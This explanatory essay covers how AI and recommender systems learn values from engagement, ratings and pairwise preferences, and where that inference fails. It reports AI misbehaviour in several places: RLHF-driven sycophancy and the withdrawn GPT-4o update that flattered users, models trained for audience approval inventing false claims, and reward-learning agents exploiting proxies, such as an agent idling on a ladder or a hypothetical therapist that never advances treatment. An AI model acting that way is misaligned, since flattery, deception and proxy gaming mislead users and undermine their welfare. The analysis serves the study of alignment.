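| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
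| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked list, which suggested that they preferred it. When the researchers asked, users said they liked its tweets only very slightly more overall, and liked its political tweets less. The audit also found much more anger with the ranked list, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking gives people a feed they dislike.

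Milli and colleagues built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of about twenty. This list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in Twitter's list. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without making the list more one-sided.

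These comparisons are limited by a pool of only twenty tweets, about half of which engagement ranking had already selected. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also captured only one moment on the platform, which has since been renamed, and its owner's priorities may have changed how it ranks tweets.

### Ratings and approval

A rating is at least a judgement, but it records how something looks to the rater at the time, which may be before she knows how it turned out. If the route planner asks the cyclist to rate a route on the map, she may well give the unlit towpath five stars. If it asks after the ride, she will know how dark the path was. Chatbots mostly get ratings of the first kind. A user can see at a glance whether an answer is fluent, confident and in line with her own opinion, but checking whether it is true may take an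 hour.

This favours sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which data labellers preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant share of the time. Even a slight preference can have a large effect after training. Suppose people compare two equally good answers and 55% of the time choose the one that agrees with them. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score gap of 0.2. By the RLHF formula given earlier, a model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree 88% of the time when the drift penalty β is 0.1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.05.

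*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews findings that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF, and notes that earlier work often left open whether the cause was the learned reward, the training algorithm or both. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers cannot convey everything behind the judge's preference. That argument is convincing for more data of the same kind, but less so for comparisons by people who have checked the facts first, or who judge the advice a month after taking it, since those people would often choose differently.

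### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals together, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

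OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results instead.

The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the trial. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the flattery because they compared the model's behaviour with a written description of how it should behave.

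The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

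The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data in training risky, because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still finds the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both may be right, because a company can use thumbs-downs to find faults without training a model to get thumbs-ups.

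### How people respond to flattery

The most thorough study of flattery by chatbots is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 11 models more than 11,000 questions and statements about personal matters and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed it 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a signature. The 11 models included GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

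Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse or not to endorse what they had done.

| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with non-sycophantic ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
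|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot with similar questions. Some described it as objective or fair when it was only echoing their view. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some people that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

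Participants rated the endorsing replies higher than the disapproving ones, but were less willing to make amends after reading them. It is clearer that this was worse judgement in the imagined disputes, where forum users had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In the real conflicts nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving replies. A reward model trained on these participants' ratings would still have learned to score endorsing replies higher.

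### Training a model to win over an audience

Sales, votes and likes are also forms of approval, and companies and campaigns compete for them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this competition affects language models. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages at a time and picked the one they preferred.

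El and Zou then trained each model on the messages most of the audience had picked. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims in messages about products, candidates and stories that the models had not seen in training. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

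| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

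The best-known result is the fifth row, which the paper's abstract describes as a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Disinformation nearly tripled from a low starting point, and GPT-4o still detected none in about 95% of the posts. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. In the detailed results, the two sales figures come from different training methods and the two election figures from different models, so the rows above are more reliable for comparison.

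The false claims were often small. The original Qwen or Llama might write a pitch for a watch case without naming the material, while the trained version added that it was soft silicone, a detail missing from the product description. One post about a bombing reported 80 deaths instead of 78. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them, so an invented detail could win approval and wouldn't lose any for being false. Real customers can sometimes look things up or return the product, and El and Zou acknowledge that training on real people's feedback might reduce the problem.

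El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales claims rose again, by 18% on average across models and training methods, and populist language in campaign messages rose by 19%. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people, at least in sales. Nobody ran a similar test with real voters or social media users. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on only 20 examples for each kind of harm. That is very few for measuring how often false claims appear, because GPT-4o found them in fewer than 8% of messages. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can increase deception even when nobody asks the model to deceive, but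 it is weaker evidence about the size of the increase.

### What these signals do well

Engagement data costs almost nothing to collect and covers nearly everyone who uses a service. Bots and paid clicks aside, it is also hard for an individual to fake, because watching a two-hour documentary takes two hours. Telling a survey that one likes documentaries takes a second, and the answer may describe the person one would like to be. In the two-selves model, when nothing in the content hooks the impulsive self, improving the content raises both session length and the user's welfare. Some real content is probably close to this, such as a language course, which is likely to be worth something to people who keep using it.

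Asking people what they want also has problems. Few users answer surveys, and those who do may differ from the rest. The Twitter audit found that people's stated preferences favoured their own political side, and participants in the flattery experiments said they preferred the flattery. What people know and have in mind when they respond therefore seems to matter more than whether they are observed or asked.

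Many platforms have tried to combine the two. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, including specialists from seven major platforms. The participants saw a lot of unused potential in signals such as surveys, but also serious obstacles, including the quantity and quality of the data.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that uses survey answers to help rank short videos. Randomly chosen viewers see one question in their feed and answer it on a five-point scale. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) quotes the question as "How well does this video match your interests?" Lakhani's *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (2026) reports that Meta's usual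 signals identified what people wanted to see with 48.3% precision, and that the survey model raised this to 63.2%. Meta says that engagement, retention and satisfaction all increased, and that viewers saw more niche, high-quality videos.

These are Meta's own figures, but they make it plausible that even one question can add information that clicks and watch time lack. But the question covers only how well a video matches someone's interests, and a video can match them perfectly and still keep her up until two in the morning. Engagement also rose along with satisfaction, so the results don't show what Meta would do if viewers' answers favoured a ranking that made them watch less.

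## Why the same choices fit many different values

Even with a complete record of what a person does and of every comparison they would make, a company might be unable to work out what the person values. This is the problem of identifiability. A value function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out from all others. Some ambiguity is harmless, such as the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores, but it matters when the functions that fit the data would lead to different actions.

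### Goals and mistakes

The cyclist regularly takes a 26-minute route with one busy junction instead of a 20-minute route with three. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her goal | A short ride with few junctions | She picks the best route | The 26-minute route |
| An error | The fastest ride | She wrongly believes the quiet route is faster | The 20-minute route |
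| The opposite goal | A long ride with many junctions | She always picks the worst route by her own standard | The slowest, busiest ride in the city |

All three predict the same choice. The last one seems absurd, but only because of what we already believe about people.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a decision rule, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The proof chooses a decision rule that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. An AI system that knows only the behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward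 function. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler theory. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the decision rule. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. Some silly explanations come very close to that minimum:

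- The person wants nothing and behaves this way anyway.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants, at every moment, to avoid doing what they do, and always fails.

A realistic explanation has to specify which biases a person has and how strong they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the realistic explanation longer, so a preference for simplicity favours the silly ones. Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the decision rule adds almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the points about silly and reversed explanations for any programming language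 that can express a few basic operations briefly, but they argue, without proving, that the realistic explanation is longer.

The same choice can plausibly fit opposite goals. In one poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may be trying to win money because she trusts the odds, or trying to flatter Bob by losing to him because his confidence convinces her that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but calling is sensible in both cases given what she believes about his cards.

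### Which assumptions help

People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions", which people do not learn from behaviour alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. A machine would need this assumption even though it seems too obvious to mention.

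Modest assumptions can narrow down a person's goals considerably. If we assume the cyclist picks the route she prefers more often than not, we can rule out the opposite goal. To find out whether she is mistaken about journey times, the app could show her accurate ones. If she then switches to the 20-minute route, she probably wanted speed all along. This test assumes that accurate information brings people's choices closer to their goals, which few people would dispute. Similarly, we could watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards.

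*Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists further options. Researchers can specify a bias exactly, such as a known tendency to overvalue the near future, and then infer goals. They can also learn biases and goals together, starting from the assumption that people are roughly rational. Other options are to study how the brain makes decisions, or to assume that what people say about their values mostly agrees with what they do. Any fixed model of human error will be wrong somewhere, so researchers hope that a roughly correct one is good enough. Leaving the system uncertain about people's goals doesn't remove the problem, because once it has all the data, it will average the remaining candidates and maximise the result, which is again a single value function.

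The impossibility result is correct, but it applies to a learner that assumes nothing about human error beyond a preference for simple explanations. Working systems assume much more. The Bradley–Terry model, for instance, assumes that mistakes are random and less frequent when one option is much better. The practical danger is that such assumptions can be wrong, for example when people consistently prefer flattery to useful criticism.

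A system that learns about people's errors can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that tries to get people to watch videos to the end. With full knowledge of a user's preferences and weaknesses, it succeeded about 77% of the time, but the user lost 2.4 points of value per video compared with doing something else. A recommender that always chose the video the user would like best succeeded only 46% of the time, and the user gained about 3 points. These numbers depend on the simulation's design, which assumes that tricks such as cliffhangers make people watch without giving them anything of value. Still, a model of human error is safer in a system that aims to satisfy people than in one that aims to keep them watching.

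### When many people's judgements become one score

Reward models usually learn from many people's judgements, and the training data often omit who made each one and why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. It includes the judge's identity, the instructions they followed, and any information they had that the model lacks.

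Suppose a chatbot could adopt policy A or policy B. Compared with B, A makes 75% of users better off by 1 point each and 25% worse off by 10 points each. If everyone picks the policy that is better for them, A wins 75% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln 3, or 1.10, above B. But switching from B to A changes average welfare by

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75

The fitted score would be the same whatever the minority stood to lose:

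| Loss to each person in the minority | Fitted score of A minus B | Average change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | +0.73 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.10 | −1.75 |
| 100 | 1.10 | −24.25 |

The comparisons are identical in these rows, so no method could tell the rows apart using the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always rank options correctly by average welfare from such data. They give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from richer families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The few students who need the grant may then never hear of it.

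With more than two options, the fit follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by their average chance of beating another option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores give exactly this ranking if there are enough data and they cover all pairs equally often. This happens because training settles when the scores predict as many wins for each option as it actually had. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must have won more often.

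An option can lose under the Borda count even if it beats every other option head-to-head. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins both its contests, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, about 0.3 above A. If the data contained only A and B, the fit would put A first, so adding an answer that nobody likes best changes the winner. The rule also rewards dishonesty, because the 60% could make A win by falsely claiming to like B least, which would lower B's average to 40%.

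Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitted scores do rank options by average welfare when the differences between judges act like ordinary noise, independent and with the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because the information matters far more to some students than to others. Average welfare isn't obviously the right target, since it can let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. The Borda count limits their influence, which is sometimes an advantage.

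The comparison with elections has limits too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless answers, and the model changes while people are still judging those answers.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns an average and a spread for each option. Training adjusts both so that, when one score is drawn at random from each of two options' ranges, each option scores higher about as often as people chose it. A wide spread is a sign that something missing from the data affected people's judgements.

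They tested this on a dataset in which people had judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The training data did not show which standard applied to each pair. When they trained the model on only one kind of judgement, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they combined the data, the figure fell to 53%, so the method detected the conflict between the two standards.

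They then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. It uses a second version of the distributional model, which learns a probability for each of several possible scores.

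| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, combined data, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring rates each answer near the bottom of its range, so a helpful answer scores badly if some judgements suggest it is harmful. The improvement comes from this caution, since the distributional model without it did worse than the standard model. Caution makes sense when a single serious objection should count heavily, but it may be less suitable for the Pell Grant example, where users disagree about information that a few of them badly need.

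A spread also doesn't explain why people disagree or how much is at stake for them. In the example with policies A and B, it could reveal a conflict but couldn't show whether the minority would lose 0.1 points or 100. Raheja and Pochhi report a related result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify the types of people in a mixed group, but rankings of three or more answers can make this possible. For example, suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, just as it would in a group where all six possible rankings were equally common. Full rankings would distinguish the two groups, because B always comes second in the first group.

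### Differences that people don't notice

An even split can also mean that people missed something important. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Two medical answers may look equally good to most readers even if one gives a dangerous dose. Xing's model is

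ln(odds of choosing A) = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

Attention measures how strongly the true difference affects the choice. The default is a tendency to choose A regardless of value, perhaps because it is longer or appears first. If people choose A 55% of the time, the left side is 0.2, which is compatible with very different situations:

| Value of A minus B | Attention | Default | Interpretation |
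|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | A is slightly better |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | A is much better, but hardly anyone notices |
| −1 | 1 | 1.2 | B is better, but people tend to pick A anyway |

A standard reward model assumes the first row. Xing proves that any value function can fit any set of choice rates, given suitable defaults. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result, except that the mistakes here are defaults and lapses of attention. More comparisons would measure the 0.2 more precisely but wouldn't show which row is correct.

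Low attention greatly increases the number of judgements researchers need, even when there is no default and they know how attentive people are. Xing's lower bound implies that identifying the better option with 95% reliability takes at least 81 judgements when the value difference is 0.2 and attention is 1, and at least 8,100 when attention is 0.1.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when a majority picks the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People find it hard to see that A is better than B or C, perhaps because its advantage is accuracy, but easy to see that B is better than C. At one level of attention that Xing considers, people choose A about 60% of the time against either B or C, and choose B over C 88% of the time. A's average win rate is then 60% and B's is 64%, so the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11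 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and a majority chose it over both B and C.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain that in cases like this the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice rates are closest on average to the real ones, measured by KL divergence. Pairs that appear more often in the data get more weight in that average, so the result depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developers happened to collect. In Xing's example, if the data contained only a third as many comparisons of B with C as of each other pair, the fit would put A first, even though nobody's judgement had changed.

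Pukdee and colleagues also tested this on artificial data. When the data followed the Bradley–Terry model, the average error in predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072. When the data broke the model's assumptions, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, although the scores were converging to the same target. More data brings the fit closer to the best Bradley–Terry approximation, which may still describe people's choices poorly.

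In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data exactly if the preferred and rejected answers in each pair come from independent sources. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may fit badly when someone creates the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

Xing looked for signs of such a misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. He kept 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and measured the share of the pattern that no set of single scores could reproduce. It was 4.2%, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when he counted ties. It also doesn't prove that attention was the cause, since combining votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern even if nobody has cyclic preferences.

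Response times may help to distinguish small differences from hidden ones. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. But people judging bars know what to look for, whereas someone reading a fluent answer with a hidden error may choose quickly and confidently, so response times could mislead in the cases that matter most.

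### When means look like ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a different ambiguity. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, and she has made no mistake.

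Marklund and colleagues give a simple example of how a system that treats a means as an end can do great harm. The system's task has three stages: waiting, effort and payoff. Each step of waiting is worth 0, effort is worth −1, and the payoff is worth M. At each waiting step, the system has a small chance of moving on to effort. From effort, it can either stay where it is or continue to the payoff, after which it has to wait again. If M is 20 and the chance is 1 in 50, a full cycle takes 52 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.37 per step.

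Suppose a proxy adds 1 point for effort instead of subtracting 1, because effort leads to something good. Completing the cycle earns about 0.40 proxy points per step, but staying in the effort stage forever earns 1. A system that maximises the proxy therefore never collects the payoff and loses 1 point of true value at every step, the worst possible result in this example.

Standard reward learning can produce an even larger error. People who compare short clips of behaviour often consider where each clip is heading. A clip that ends at the foot of a ladder may look better than one that ends in a corner, even if neither has achieved anything yet. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge clips by the reward collected so far plus the value they expect later, while the learning method assumes that they judge only the reward. They prove that if each comparison shows two possible next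 steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the expected future value, up to a constant. In the example, this gives

| Stage | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Effort | −1 | 18.3 |
| Payoff | 20 | 19.6 |

The effort stage now looks almost as good as the payoff, and the system can stay there as long as it likes.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then builds up to longer periods. An AI therapist rewarded for each short success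 might never move on to longer ones, especially since a cured patient would stop coming and bring no further reward.

The danger is greatest when the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly but a promising intermediate step is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-stage example and expect it to apply more widely. A developer would probably notice a therapist that never made progress, but fixing that might leave other intermediate steps for the system to exploit.

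*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a remedy that learns the reward and the expected future value together, and scores each clip by the reward collected plus the value of the situation where it ends. This matches how Marklund and colleagues assume people judge clips, but it needs suitable comparisons. If both clips show a single step from the same place, people's choices depend only on the expected future value. To recover the reward from those choices, a system would also need to know what people predict will happen next, and those predictions may be wrong.

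## How human preferences are structured

So far the cyclist has had a value function, and the difficulty has been finding it. Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that people have one to find. The usual test comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If a person's preferences meet four conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some numerical function:

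- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: her preference between A and B stays the same if each comes with the same fixed chance of getting C instead.

The theorem also takes for granted that her preferences exist before anyone asks about them and don't change with the form of the question. A system that learns from her answers needs both to be true.

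### Answers that depend on the question

People may prefer one bet when choosing between two and the other when putting a price on each, even though both methods should reveal the same preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found pairs of bets with this pattern in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, these two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

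In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and when they did, they usually put a higher price on the long shot. For 127 students, this happened every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students who reversed had rated the strength of their original preference as highly as those who didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

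After two more experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). The 44 players used their own money, and seven of them worked as dealers. The table shows how often players who chose each bet put a higher price on the other.

| Experiment | People | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
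|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, bets played for money | 14 | 56% | 11% |
| Selling prices, casino | 44 | 81% | 10% |

The reversals went mostly in one direction, whereas random errors would produce them in both. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the experiment with buying prices, which used 49 pairs of bets, a larger prize for the long shot made people bid more for it but had no effect on how often they chose it.

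The casino players also faced bets that lost money on average. For these bets the effect reversed, as the explanation predicts. Players seemed to start from the amount they could lose when setting a price, and in 76% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot, they priced it as the worse bet. If they had simply been overpricing bets, or trying to keep them for the fun of playing, the effect should have disappeared.

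This pattern violates procedure invariance, the assumption that different ways of asking produce the same ranking. For many of these people, a value function learned from choices would rank the safe bet first, while one learned from prices would rank the long shot first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes results like this to show that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they need to make a decision. The form of the question can then influence which reasons they use.

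### Gains, losses and starting points

A fixed score also assumes that an outcome is worth the same wherever a person starts from. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested this in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990) by giving coffee mugs to a random half of the participants and letting everyone trade. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half of the mugs should have changed hands. Far fewer did, even when people had chances to learn how the market worked. In one experiment the median seller asked $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. Tokens with a fixed cash value traded at the expected rate, so the trouble of trading doesn't explain why so few mugs were sold.

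The standard explanation is loss aversion: people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more. In the simplest version, a gain of x is worth x and a loss of x is worth −λx. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. With that value, a person would accept a coin flip that could lose them $100 only if it could win them more than $195.50. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this mean with Tversky and Kahneman's original estimate of 2.25 and with a mean of 1.31 from an earlier review of 17 studies of gambles. In some laboratory samples, roughly a quarter of people gave gains more weight than losses.

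For the route planner, this means the rate at which the cyclist trades time against busy junctions depends on her usual route. Suppose λ is 2 and that, with no usual route, she would accept four extra minutes to avoid one busy junction.

| Her usual route | What a switch involves | When she switches |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, three junctions | Gains two fewer junctions (worth 8), loses m minutes (worth −2m) | Only if it adds less than 4 minutes |
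| Quiet, one junction | Gains m minutes (worth m), loses two junctions' worth of calm (worth −16) | Only if it saves more than 16 minutes |

The routes are six minutes apart, so she stays with whichever one she already uses. A planner that learned from her choices would infer that avoiding a junction is worth less than three minutes to her if she usually takes the faster route, and more than three if she usually takes the slower one. If the planner's makers had picked her usual route for her, the estimate would partly reflect their choice of default.

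### The other options on the menu

Adding a third option can change how people choose between the first two. In a well-known study published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When other participants were also offered a less attractive pen, hardly anyone chose it, but 46% took the elegant one. If each option had a fixed score and people picked the highest, with some random noise that didn't depend on which options were available, adding an option could never increase the share of people who chose one of the others.

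Fang and colleagues state that developers who extend the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options are assuming Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. In the pen experiment, contrary to the axiom, these odds rose from about 0.6 to 0.9.

The axiom can fail even for people who choose sensibly. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue, and nobody cares about the colour. The axiom requires the odds of car against red bus to stay at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option would get a third of commuters. The share who drive would fall from 50% to 33%, even though only the colour of some buses has changed.

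Many training comparisons come from lists of more than two answers, as InstructGPT's did. If a poor answer in the list makes a similar but better one more appealing, the resulting pairs will include that added appeal in the better answer's value.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A hiring manager compares candidates two at a time. She picks the one with the higher ability score, unless the scores are less than 15 points apart. In that case she treats the difference as too small to matter and picks the more experienced candidate.

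| Candidate | Ability | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 1 |
| B | 120 | 2 |
| C | 110 | 3 |

A and B are 10 points apart, so she picks B over A. B and C are also 10 points apart, so she picks C over B. But A and C are 20 points apart, so she picks A over C. Her choices break transitivity, and no set of scores can reproduce them, because B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C.

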